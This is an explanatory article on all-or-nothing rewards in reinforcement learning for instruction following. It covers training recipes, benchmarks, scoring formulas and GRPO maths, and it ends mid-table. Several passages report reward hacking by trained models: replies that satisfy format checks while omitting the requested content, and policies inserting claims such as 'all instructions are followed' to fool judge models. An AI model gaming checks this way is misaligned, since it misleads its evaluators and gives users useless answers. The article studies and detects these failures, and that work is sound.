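# All-or-nothing rewards and how trained language models follow instructions

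## What is an all-or-nothing reward, and where is it used?

An all-or-nothing reward is a scoring rule for training language models. It gives a response 1 if the response meets every requirement on a list and 0 if it misses any. The rule is used in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, receives scores for them and learns to produce more responses like those that scored well. The main alternative is partial credit, where the reward grows with the number or share of requirements met. During 2025 and 2026, several developers adopted the all-or-nothing rule to teach models to follow instructions with many conditions. They also use it for programming and for tasks in which a model operates software tools.

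An ordinary instruction might ask for a summary of the causes of the First World War in exactly three paragraphs, each under 40 words, with the word "therefore" used exactly once. The summary is the request, and the three conditions are constraints. The constraints come from an example in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Amazon trained an open model. The request and the constraints are all requirements, meaning things a response must do to count as successful.

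Given such an instruction, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, so two samples will usually differ. Researchers call this probability distribution the policy and each response sampled during training a rollout. A verifier decides whether a rollout meets a given requirement. A few lines of Python can count paragraphs, count words and look for "therefore". No short program can determine whether the text is a decent summary of the causes of the war, so developers either have a second language model judge this or leave it unchecked. The reward is a single number computed from all these verdicts.

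Training on rewards of this sort is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the older reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a network that has learned from human preferences to estimate how good a response is. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook, contrasts two prompts. One asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, which has no definitive right answer, so scoring it means judging clarity and completeness. The other asks for the sum of the primes below 20, which is 77, so a program can extract the model's final number and compare it with the correct answer.

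### The training loop

Most of the recipes in this field use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One round of it goes like this.

1. Sample. The training program takes one prompt and draws a group of rollouts from the policy, often 16.
2. Check. The verifiers examine each rollout, and their verdicts become one reward per rollout.
3. Compare. The program averages the rewards in the group and subtracts that average from each rollout's own reward. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
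4. Reinforce. The program adjusts the model's weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

If 4 of 16 summaries of the war earn a reward of 1, the group average is 0.25, so a passing summary has an advantage of 0.75 and a failing one has an advantage of −0.25. The loop then moves on to other prompts and may return to earlier ones later. In the instruction-following stage that Chang and colleagues describe, each of the 90 steps covered 256 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, for a total of roughly 369,000 scored responses.

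Some versions of the algorithm divide the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. Some add a KL penalty for moving away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, which is meant to preserve what the model could already do. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a version that does neither. In all of these versions, only the combined reward enters the update. If a rollout failed because its second paragraph ran long, the reward doesn't identify that as the reason, so the way the checks are combined matters.

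### One check and several checks

The phrase "binary reward" can refer to either of two design choices, which are easy to confuse. The first is what a single check returns. The paragraph counter could return only 0 or 1, or it could also return values in between, such as 0.7 for four paragraphs when the instruction asked for three. The second is how to combine the results of several checks into one reward.

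A reward can give partial credit even when every check is strictly binary. In *RECAST*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) have each check return 0 or 1 and set the reward to the share of constraints that a response satisfies. They argue that one holistic score cannot identify which constraints a response violated, whereas an average at least reflects each of them. Other tasks have a single graded check, so there is nothing to combine. For open-ended chat, *Olmo 3* uses a judge model to give a score between 0 and 1. When an instruction contains only one constraint, all the ways of combining checks give the same reward, apart from a scale factor, so experiments on single-constraint prompts cannot distinguish between these methods.

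Suppose the policy writes a summary with three paragraphs and one "therefore", but its second paragraph has 46 words. The checks return 1, 0 and 1. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer example, in which a user wanted a guide to hikes in the Ozarks. A human expert broke the instruction into seven yes-or-no criteria, such as the number of hikes, their order and the format of the times. The response met six criteria but failed overall because the trail names were in bold but not also in italics and underlined.

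The table below shows both responses' scores under four rules. Here c₁ to cₙ are the results of n binary checks, and w₁ to wₙ are weights the developer chooses.

| Rule | Reward | War summary (2 of 3 checks passed) | Hiking guide (6 of 7 passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction (all-or-nothing) | c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ | 0 | 0 |
| Average | (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Weighted sum, all weights 1 | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ | 2 (maximum 3) | 6 (maximum 7) |
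| Half conjunction, half average | 0.5 × conjunction + 0.5 × average | 0.33 | 0.43 |

When every check is binary, the product is the same as a logical AND, because a single zero makes the whole reward zero. The guide meets six of the seven criteria and fails only on the trail names, so it earns nothing under the product, and fixing the names would earn it the full reward. Under the average, fixing them would add one seventh of the full reward, the same as fixing any other fault. A weighted sum lets a developer count the word limit twice as much as the "therefore" criterion, but it still gives partial credit.

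Two published rules don't fit neatly into any of these rows. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, sort constraints into hard ones, which code can check, and soft ones, such as style, which need a judge. A response gets one 0-or-1 score for meeting all the hard constraints and another for meeting all the soft ones. The reward is the average of the two, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If the instruction about the war also asked for a neutral tone and the summary had one, the overlong paragraph would lower the reward to 0.5. Breaking the other two hard constraints as well would not lower it further. Peng and colleagues mention that the two scores could be multiplied instead, which would turn the rule into a full conjunction.

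*LsrIF* (2026) bases the reward on the logical structure of the instruction. It averages the scores for constraints that apply at the same time. When an instruction prescribes steps in order, each failed step reduces the credit for later steps by a fixed factor. When an instruction contains an "if", the branch that does not apply has no effect on the reward.

None of the formulas measures whether a response fulfills the request unless someone has written a check for that. With only the three constraint checks, three short paragraphs of filler containing one "therefore" would earn the full reward under both the conjunction and the average. Changing the combination rule does not fix this, because the requirement is missing from the list.

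### From maths answers to rubrics

Reinforcing a model for correct answers is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, as Lambert notes, and several groups tried it in 2022 and 2023, using known answers to train language models to reason. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) later introduced the name RLVR in *Tülu 3*, along with a set of openly documented models. They had first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards", but a ground truth exists only where there is one reference answer, as in arithmetic. Countless texts satisfy a word limit, and a function can recognise any of them without a reference answer.

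Tülu 3 also applied the method to instruction following. Of its 29,946 training prompts, 14,973 combined ordinary requests with constraints from IFEval, a benchmark built on 25 constraint templates that short Python functions can check. The rest were maths problems. A correct response earned a reward of 10, and any other response earned 0. Tülu 3 used PPO, an older training algorithm related to GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict rewards, whereas GRPO uses the group average. Instruction following improved modestly, with the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rising from 81.1 to 82.4.

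Lambert and colleagues describe a verification function for each constraint template, but in their account of the training they give no rule for prompts with more than one constraint. Tülu 3 is the source of the name and of the binary check, which gives a reward of 10 or 0, but it is weak evidence that a response must satisfy every constraint to be rewarded.

Later work at the same institute is better documented. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports using RLVR on a mix of maths and constraint prompts. Switching to GRPO for the 32-billion-parameter model made a separate reward model unnecessary. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Tülu 3, wrote 29 new kinds of training constraint and attached up to six constraints to each prompt. They called the approach IF-RLVR. Their reward is a weighted sum, so a response that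 meets four constraints out of five still receives some reward. They also kept a dictionary of conflicting constraints to avoid prompts that no response could satisfy. This precaution matters even more when the reward requires every constraint to be met, because one contradictory pair then fixes the reward at 0 for every rollout.

*Olmo 3* then reused the IF-RLVR prompts, with up to five constraints each, but changed the reward to 1 if the response satisfies all constraints and 0 otherwise. These prompts made up about 30,000 of the 105,000 in the reinforcement-learning mix for its reasoning models.

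All of this work stayed with constraints that code can check. Code can't check tone, relevance, or whether an answer respects something the user mentioned earlier. Peng and colleagues compared code with a judge model, QwQ-32B, on pairs of responses in which one followed the instruction better. When the worse response had broken only hard constraints, code identified the better one in 60.6 percent of pairs and the judge in 31.5 percent. When the worse response had broken only soft constraints, code succeeded in 13.2 percent and the judge in 48.1 percent. Scores can fall below half presumably because a tie counts as a miss. Even the better verifier was often wrong, but code did better on hard constraints and the judge on soft ones, and later recipes mostly divide the work this way.

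With a judge model, a developer can write any requirement as a yes-or-no question. A rubric is a list of such questions for one instruction, such as the seven criteria for the hiking guide. He and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built RIFL, a training pipeline based on rubrics. One model writes a rubric for each training prompt, another judges responses against it, and the policy receives a reward of 1 only if the response meets every criterion. An off-the-shelf judge was unreliable, so they trained their own on verdicts from human experts. This raised the judge's F1 score for agreement with people, where 1 is perfect agreement, from 0.515 to 0.728.

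Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, had developed a similar reward in a different way. A response earns it only if it passes every code check, meets all the judge's criteria, and passes a separate check of whether it does what the user actually wanted.

### Which recipes use which rule

The most recent of these recipes is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the AI lab Reflection trained its first open-weight model. The table lists all the recipes roughly in order of publication.

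| Recipe | Who or what checks | How the checks combine | All-or-nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (Lambert and colleagues) | Code | 10 if correct, else 0; no stated rule for several constraints | Unclear |
| VerIF (Peng and colleagues) | Code for hard constraints, judge for soft | Average of one 0-or-1 score per type | Only within each type |
| IF-RLVR (Pyatkin and colleagues) | Code | Weighted sum | No |
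| IFDecorator (Guo and colleagues) | Code, judge, and a check of intent | Logical AND | Yes |
| RECAST (Guo and colleagues) | Code and judge | Average | No |
| RIFL (He and colleagues) | Judge trained on expert verdicts | Logical AND | Yes |
| Olmo 3 (*Olmo 3*) | Code | Logical AND | Yes |
| LsrIF (*LsrIF*) | Binary checks, with a reward model for soft constraints | Averages and discounts that follow the instruction's structure | No |
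| Rufus-Air (Chang and colleagues) | Code and judge | Logical AND | Yes |
| Beam (*Beam Model Technical Report*) | Code and judge | Logical AND | Yes |

These ten recipes cover only part of the field, and they leave out companies that keep their methods private. Still, Olmo 3, Rufus-Air and Beam all use a constraint reward that requires a response to meet every constraint. They are the three reports here from 2025 and 2026 that document a complete training pipeline for a general-purpose model.

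Beam and Rufus-Air apply the all-or-nothing reward to quite different material. One set of Beam's training prompts has constraints that code can verify, and a response must pass the code checks and also convince a judge that it addressed the request. A second set has no code checks, and its prompts come with an average of about 21.8 rubric criteria, all of which must pass. A third consists of conversations in which the user adds, activates or replaces instructions, and the reward depends on whether the final answer satisfies the instructions in force at that point. Rufus-Air's constraint prompts are shorter, with two to six constraints each, and its conversations average 2.7 criteria. In both cases a response that misses one criterion gets no reward, but on the long Beam rubrics this means rejecting a response that meets about 95 percent of the criteria.

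All-or-nothing rewards are also used outside instruction following. In the coding stage that Chang and colleagues describe, a program earns a reward of 1 only if it passes all the selected tests, of which there can be 50. Beam's tool-use tasks likewise give no partial credit. For code, though, Lambert lists both all-or-nothing rewards and rewards proportional to tests passed as common set-ups, and the *Olmo 3* team experimented with both.

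None of these pipelines uses only all-or-nothing rewards. When Beam answers factual questions in training, it receives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for admitting it doesn't know, and 0 for a wrong answer. For conversational quality, a judge model compares each response with a fixed reference response on a five-level scale. The developer uses all-or-nothing rewards only for tasks where it can write down what success requires.

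### Why developers want full compliance

All-or-nothing rewards are used partly because of how instruction following is defined. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), like the work on IFEval that it builds on, defines a model as following an instruction only if its output meets all the specified constraints. Under that definition, a response that meets four out of five constraints has not followed the instruction, and a reward of 0.8 measures something other than the goal.

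The definition is practical because missing one requirement can make a response useless. Pyatkin and colleagues argue that a useful output must match everything the user specified, not just the general topic. A product description that exceeds a web form's character limit will not fit in the form. A data file with one missing bracket will not load, however good the data. Chang and colleagues quote a criterion that requires a response to avoid shellfish dishes because the user mentioned an allergy at the start of the conversation. One shellfish dish would make the menu unsafe even if the others were fine. Guo and colleagues, the RECAST group, point to company assistants that must follow long lists of business rules. They also found that models at the time rarely met every constraint. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, did so on 22.5 percent of their easiest test instructions and 7 percent of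 their hardest.

A response can miss a requirement and still be useful. The hiking guide with bold but unslanted trail names would still help a hiker, yet an all-or-nothing reward scores it like a blank page. How well the rule fits therefore depends on which requirements are on the list. Chang and colleagues include only conditions that a response must satisfy, leaving out those that would be nice to have. When they added optional criteria, bringing the total to around ten per prompt, the policy began to write long, repetitive responses to cover as many criteria as possible. With only necessary conditions on the list, responses grew shorter over training. The comparison changed both the number and the kind of criteria, so it does not show that the optional ones caused the difference. Beam's much longer rubrics suggest that length alone need not rule the method out. Beam's reward also counts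 only criteria that its developers marked as required.

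## How are the effects measured?

Training with an all-or-nothing reward can make a model meet a request's listed requirements more often and change how well it answers the request. Most instruction-following benchmarks measure only how often responses meet the requirements. Researchers who suspected that high-scoring models were giving poor answers had to add other methods, including ratings by judge models, likelihoods and traps.

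### Constraints that code can check

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built IFEval, whose 25 constraint templates include a minimum number of words, a ban on commas and a fixed closing phrase. They made each prompt by adding one to three randomly chosen constraints to an ordinary request. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, then edited every prompt by hand. The final set has 541 prompts.

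Simple checks can fail on trivial details. In one example, an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts that sentence in bold, the extra asterisks make an exact comparison fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore report two versions of each score. For strict accuracy, the program checks the response as written. For loose accuracy, it checks eight versions of the response and counts the constraint as met if any version passes. These are the original response and every version that can be made with one or more of three edits: deleting the asterisks, deleting the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") and deleting the last line.

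Loose accuracy errs in the other direction, by passing some responses that break a constraint. For example, a response that exceeds a word limit can pass once the program deletes its first line. The program also looks for a passing version separately for each constraint, so a response can pass them all even if no single version of it does. Suppose a summary of the causes of the First World War must have three paragraphs of at most 40 words each. A response has three one-line paragraphs, but the last is 46 words long. The full text passes the paragraph count, and the text without its last line passes the word limit.

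Accuracy can also be counted in two ways. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met, pooled over all prompts. Combining this choice with the previous one gives four scores. GPT-4's scores in November 2023 were as follows.

| GPT-4 on IFEval | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level | 76.89% | 79.30% |
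| Instruction-level | 83.57% | 85.37% |

All four numbers are calculated from the same responses. The prompt-level row corresponds to an all-or-nothing reward, and the instruction-level row to partial credit. "Strict" means only that the program does not clean up the text before checking it. If a response meets two of three constraints, it therefore still gets partial credit under strict instruction-level scoring but none under loose prompt-level scoring.

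The two ideas are easy to mix up. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, describes the strict setting as one in which a response must satisfy all its constraints, but that is the prompt-level rule. A result labelled only "IFEval strict" could therefore come from either row of the table. Other papers use "strict" in different senses. The IFDecorator paper by Guo and colleagues uses "strict reward" for a judge's checklist of specific questions, as opposed to one general question. Pyatkin and colleagues call a set of training pairs strict if the preferred response in each pair meets every constraint.

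By 2025 many leading models scored above 80 percent on IFEval, and Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most of them had overfitted to its 25 templates. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new constraints. One requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires words that begin with successive letters of the alphabet. Most of the 300 prompts add one or two constraints to a real user's chatbot request, and annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. In a multi-turn version, the model first answers the request, and the user then asks for a rewrite that follows the constraint. IFBench keeps the distinction between strict and loose accuracy.

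When IFBench appeared, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent. By 2026, Grok 4.3 (Medium) led the *IFBench Benchmark*, a running leaderboard from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 83.3 percent, followed by Grok 4.20 (Reasoning) and MiniMax-M3, both with 82.9 percent. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) point out that the firm assesses instruction following with this score alone, which does not measure how well a response answers the request.

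### Requirements that need a judge

*FollowBench* (2023) covers constraints on style, content and situation as well as format, so it relies partly on a judge model. Each test item starts with a simple instruction and adds one constraint per level, up to five. The judge receives the successive versions of the instruction, which helps it identify what each level added. The hard satisfaction rate is the share of instructions for which the response meets every constraint, and the soft satisfaction rate is the average share of constraints met. A third metric, consistent satisfaction levels, counts the consecutive levels the model passes, starting from the first. A model that passes levels 1, 2 and 4 but fails level 3 scores 2.

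In AdvancedIF, He and colleagues had human experts write both the prompts and the rubrics. The experts kept only prompts on which a model had failed in the final turn, so the benchmark is hard by design. Its 1,645 dialogues fall into three groups:

- 402 single prompts with many instructions, averaging 7.4 criteria each;
- 736 conversations in which the last answer must respect earlier turns, averaging 6.1 criteria;
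- 507 conversations governed by a system prompt, meaning standing instructions from the developer, averaging 9.8 criteria.

OpenAI's o3-mini judges each criterion, and a response passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-5, the best model in the published results, had an average pass rate of 77.9 percent across the three groups. Yoon and colleagues, who use only the single prompts, report both this full pass rate and the share of all criteria met. In their results, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, met 70.1 percent of the criteria but fully satisfied only 30.9 percent of the prompts.

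Rubrics like these cover part of the request as well as the constraints. The first criterion for the hiking guide requires the response to recommend five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, so filler text would fail it. But the experts avoided prompts that overlapped with tests of factual knowledge, so a guide to trails that don't exist might still meet every criterion.

### Why full pass rates fall so fast

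If a model meets each of five independent requirements 80 percent of the time, it meets all five in about 33 percent of cases (0.8⁵). The average share of requirements met is still 80 percent. The table shows the full pass rate for other numbers of requirements. The last row has about as many requirements as the long rubrics in Beam's training.

| Independent requirements | Each met 80% of the time | Each met 95% of the time | Each met 99% of the time |
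|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 51% | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 90% |
| 22 | 0.7% | 32% | 80% |

As constraints are added, real scores fall more slowly than they would if each constraint failed independently, because failures cluster. When Guo and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on FollowBench, its hard satisfaction rate was 66.2 percent with one constraint and 38.6 percent with five. Five independent constraints of the same difficulty would have lowered it to about 13 percent. Part of the difference comes from the mix of instructions. At five constraints, the model fully satisfied 77 percent of the instructions that set up a situation and none of those built around examples. An average over such unequal groups can't fall as fast as it would if all the instructions were equally hard.

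The choice of metric affects how large an improvement looks. If training raises the success rate on each of five independent requirements from 80 to 90 percent, the share of requirements met rises by 10 points. The full pass rate, which counts only responses that meet all five, rises by 26 points, from 33 to 59 percent. This metric defines success the same way an all-or-nothing reward does, so a comparison of that reward with partial credit should also report the share of requirements met.

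### Rating the answer itself

Requiring a minimum standard of quality is a crude way to make a compliance score account for bad answers. In its version of IFEval, *Jais 2* gives zero to any response that is incoherent, excessively repetitive or in the wrong language, however many constraints it meets. This penalizes gibberish, but a fluent reply that ignores the question can still score well.

Pyatkin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a judge. They removed the constraint from the prompt, showed the judge the remaining request and the response, and asked for a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. The judge's instructions also include considering how well the response conforms to the constraints, which the judge can't see. Yoon and colleagues reuse the wording and call the result response quality. For leading commercial and open models, they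 average the ratings of three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For their own training experiments, they mostly use GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

A judge that isn't shown a constraint may penalise a response for the constraint's side effects. One IFBench constraint forbids all spaces and line breaks, and another asks for every Nth word to be in French. Even a careful answer that followed either one would look strange to a judge that saw only the rest of the request. This complicates comparisons between models, because a model that obeys more constraints also produces more of these side effects. Yoon and colleagues partly address this by sorting prompts by whether the model passed the constraint check before and after training. Where it passed both times, both responses follow the constraint, so the constraint is less likely to explain a fall in the rating.

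They also compare responses to the same request with and without its constraint. Given one request alone, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, wrote an explanation rated 9.33. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but was rated 2.00. The model could clearly answer the question, and including five numbers in an explanation isn't difficult, so the constraint can hardly explain the drop in this case. With harsher constraints, the size of the drop is harder to interpret.

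Ratings on a ten-point scale can drift, so Yoon and colleagues also compare pairs of trained models directly. GPT-5.6 Sol judges each pair of responses twice, in opposite orders, and a model wins only if the judge prefers its response both times. If neither model wins, the result is a tie and counts as half a win for each. The adjusted win rate is (W + 0.5T) / (W + T + L), where W, T and L are the numbers of wins, ties and losses.

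### How expected is the response?

A different measure needs no judge. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the response. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a response given both:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator does not depend on the response, so two factors determine which response is best. The first, p(c | y, x), represents whether the response meets the constraints, and verifiers can approximate it. The second, p(y | x), is how probable the response would be if the user had made only the request, and a constraint check does not measure it.

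To estimate the missing factor, Yoon and colleagues take a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and give it the request without the constraints. They then compute how strongly that copy, π, would have expected each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the response:

ℓ(y; x) = (1/T) × Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Dividing by T, the number of tokens, puts short and long responses on the same scale. Scores are normally negative, and a score closer to zero means a more expected response. In one published example, a user asks for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence. The original model's eleven-sentence answer scores −1.25, or a typical probability of about 29 percent per token. A model trained on constraint checks gave one sentence about relativistic speed and then remarked that every sentence ends with an emoji. That reply scores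 −5.05, or about 0.6 percent per token. The judge also rated the original model's answer higher, giving it a 5 and the other reply a 2.

The measure takes little compute because it requires only a single pass of a model that many training set-ups already keep in memory. However, it only approximates quality. A good answer written entirely in capitals would probably score poorly, since the bare request doesn't call for them. Repetition inflates the score, because a phrase that has already appeared many times is easy to predict. A score far below the original model's is a warning sign, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better answer.

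### Trip wires

Guo and colleagues look for known forms of cheating directly. Each of their trip wires pairs a trap instruction, which offers an obvious shortcut, with a program that detects whether a response has taken it. One trap instruction asks for a blog post title inside double angle brackets and gives the word "title" in such brackets as an example. A response that copies the example passes a constraint check that looks only for the brackets, but the trip wire detects the copied word.

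Guo and colleagues describe four patterns of this kind:

- **Format marker:** the response copies a placeholder, such as "[name]", instead of filling it in.
- **List format:** the response has the right number of list entries, but they contain nothing meaningful.
- **Repetition:** the response reaches a required count by repeating a letter or word, as in "p p p".
- **Structural delimiter:** the response copies the section markers without writing proper sections.

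The macro hack rate is the share of trap instructions on which the model's response matches at least one pattern defined for that instruction. If 30 responses to 200 traps match, the rate is 15 percent, and a response that matches three patterns counts once. For a set of traps T, with D_I the patterns for instruction I and R(I) the model's response, the formula is:

MHR = (1/|T|) × Σ 1[some pattern in D_I matches R(I)]

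The reward never includes the trip-wire results. If it did, the policy would learn to avoid these particular patterns, perhaps by switching to other shortcuts, and a low rate would no longer show that it had stopped cheating in general. Guo and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Even with this precaution, the macro hack rate is informative mainly when it is high, because a model that cheats only in ways the patterns don't cover scores zero.

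### How reliable are the judges?

The accuracy of rubric scores and quality ratings depends on the models that produce them. He and colleagues tested rubric judges on held-out responses that human experts had checked criterion by criterion. The F1 score of their own judge, a Llama 4 Maverick model, rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after fine-tuning on expert verdicts for about 5,000 prompts, and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more. The off-the-shelf o3-mini, which also grades AdvancedIF, scored 0.723, so differences of a point or two between models on that benchmark deserve little weight.

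All-or-nothing scoring magnifies the effect of a judge marking met criteria as unmet. Suppose a judge recognises a met criterion 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent. A flawless hiking guide would pass all seven criteria in only about 70 percent of evaluations (0.95⁷). Under partial credit, the same judge would give it an average score of 0.95. The opposite error, marking an unmet criterion as met, matters most for near misses, because a single mistake turns a response that failed one criterion into a full pass.

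A binary verdict cannot show that a constraint was only partly met. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges one constraint at a time against reference labels of yes, partial and no. It also tests whether a judge is consistent, using versions of each response altered in ways meant to keep the correct verdicts the same.

A judge that agrees with experts on ordinary responses may still be unreliable when a policy is trained against it. He and colleagues saw policies add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which can mislead the judge. This risk applies to any judge that also supplies the reward, so it helps to use a different one for evaluation. He and colleagues trained against their own judge and evaluated with o3-mini. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge FollowBench's open-ended questions in their main results, but some of their supplementary ratings come from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct,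 which was also the training judge. If a policy has learned to produce responses that Qwen overrates, those ratings will be too high.

### One response, several scores

Yoon and colleagues quote an IFBench prompt to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list that uses "!?!?" instead of bullet points. A model trained on constraint checks replied with the four names, each after a "!?!?", but no definitions. The table gives the reply's score under each scoring method. The rubric is illustrative, with one criterion for the list format and one for each definition.

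| Instrument | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| IFBench constraint check | Pass | Published by Yoon and colleagues |
| Response quality | 1 out of 10 | Published by Yoon and colleagues |
| Illustrative rubric, share of criteria met | 1 of 5 | Definition of the metric |
| Illustrative rubric, full pass | Fail | Definition of the metric |
| Floor for incoherent or repetitive text | Probably no penalty | Rule in *Jais 2* |
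| Trip wire | A hit only if this prompt is a trap with a matching list pattern | Definition of the macro hack rate |
| Likelihood given the request alone | Probably low | No published figure |

A model can meet the constraint without leaving out content. Another trained model put a definition after each "!?!?", passed the same check and got a rating of 6. The original model also wrote definitions and got a rating of 5, but it failed the check because it left out the separators. The bare list therefore ranks above the original model's answer on the constraint check but below it on response quality.

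Other degenerate responses produce a different pattern of scores. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt is a maths problem about the price of flowers, with constraints on length, keywords and highlighting, and the reply repeats the same five words in bold over and over. The floor in *Jais 2* would reduce its score to zero, and a check for repetition could catch it. Its likelihood might still be fairly high, because each word is easy to predict after the first few repetitions.

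## What does a model learn from when only full success pays?

An all-or-nothing reward only separates the rollouts in a group into successes and failures. The size and direction of a GRPO update therefore depend on how many rollouts succeeded and on what the successes have in common that the failures lack. An instruction can have so many constraints that no rollout satisfies them all, and the model then learns nothing from it.

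### From two rewards to two advantages

Let p be the share of successes in a group. The average reward is also p, because each success counts 1 and each failure 0. The variance, or average squared distance from that mean, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Standard GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. This leaves only two possible advantages:

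success: (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p) / p)

failure: −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p / (1 − p))

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives these formulas with p as the policy's true probability of success. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives a short proof with p as the share of successes observed in a group, which is the number a training program has.

If one of eight war summaries passes, the pass rate p is 0.125. The passing summary gets an advantage of √7, or about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38, so the eight advantages sum to zero.

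| Successes in a group of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reinforce | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalise |

When all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator of every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so Mroueh adds a small constant under the square root to make the advantage 0 instead of undefined. The reward then contributes nothing to the update, whether the instruction was impossible or the policy had already mastered it. A KL penalty can still change the weights, but only by pulling the policy back towards the original model.

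Between these extremes, the strength of the signal varies smoothly with the success rate p. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that the gradient for a prompt equals √(p(1 − p)) times the difference between the average direction that makes the successes more probable and the average direction that makes the failures more probable. The factor √(p(1 − p)) is 0.5 when half the rollouts succeed and 0.1 when one in a hundred does. *Olmo 3* omits the division by the standard deviation, so its factor is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 to 0.01 over the same range. The division therefore partly compensates for a low success rate.

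All failures in a group have the same advantage, and so do all successes. Mroueh works out the best next policy under a KL penalty, assuming perfect optimisation. In that policy, the original model's probability of every successful response is multiplied by one factor, and that of every failed response by a smaller one. If a careful summary that passes was originally twice as probable as passing filler, it stays twice as probable. Mroueh also proves that, under mild assumptions, repeated rounds bring the success rate above the original model's, provided the original rate was above zero.

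### Which requirement gets the push

The policy can still learn which requirement matters, even though the reward does not identify the one a rollout missed, because every success meets all of them. If the policy usually meets a requirement, many failures meet it too, so the upward and downward pushes on it mostly cancel. The update strongly reinforces meeting a requirement that the policy rarely meets, since all the successes meet it and almost none of the failures do.

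A simple calculation gives an idea of the sizes involved. It is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose the policy meets requirement i with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. Each probability has its own adjustable parameter θᵢ and follows the logistic curve pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−θᵢ)), whose slope is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Plain policy gradient moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on the expected reward. With n requirements, the push on requirement i is:

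average: pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n

all-or-nothing: (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × (1 − pᵢ)

If one requirement has a pass rate of 0.9 and another has a pass rate of 0.1, the average pushes both equally, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. The all-or-nothing reward pushes the hard one nine times as much as the easy one. The table adds three cases with five equally hard requirements.

| Case | Push under the average | Push under all-or-nothing |
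|---|---|---|
| Two requirements: the one at 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.009 |
| Two requirements: the one at 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| Five requirements, each at 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.059 |
| Five requirements, each at 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| Five requirements, each at 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.000009 |

The all-or-nothing reward concentrates the update on the requirement the policy meets least often, which is useful when one hard requirement is blocking success. But the push on each requirement also scales with the probability of meeting all the others. If the policy meets each of five requirements with probability 0.1, the all-or-nothing push is 2,000 times weaker than the push from a reward that averages the five. At 0.9 it is about three times stronger, and the two are equal at about 0.67. So in this model, partial credit gives the stronger signal early in training, and the all-or-nothing reward does later on.

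Real training differs from this model in several ways. Requirements interact: a tight word limit makes it harder to include required content. They also all depend on the same weights, so an update that improves one can damage another. The calculation uses exact expected rewards, whereas GRPO uses a handful of samples. It also leaves out the KL penalty, the limits on the size of each update and the division by the standard deviation. That division would magnify the effect of any success, but with five requirements each met with probability 0.1, only about one group of eight in 12,500 would contain a success.

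### How often the signal is missing

If a prompt has five independent requirements and the model meets each one half the time, one rollout in 32 meets all five. The chance that a group of eight rollouts contains no success is (31/32)⁸, or about 78 percent. The next table gives this chance for other pass rates and group sizes.

| Pass rate on each of five requirements | No success in 8 rollouts | No success in 16 | No success in 64 |
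|---|---|---|---|
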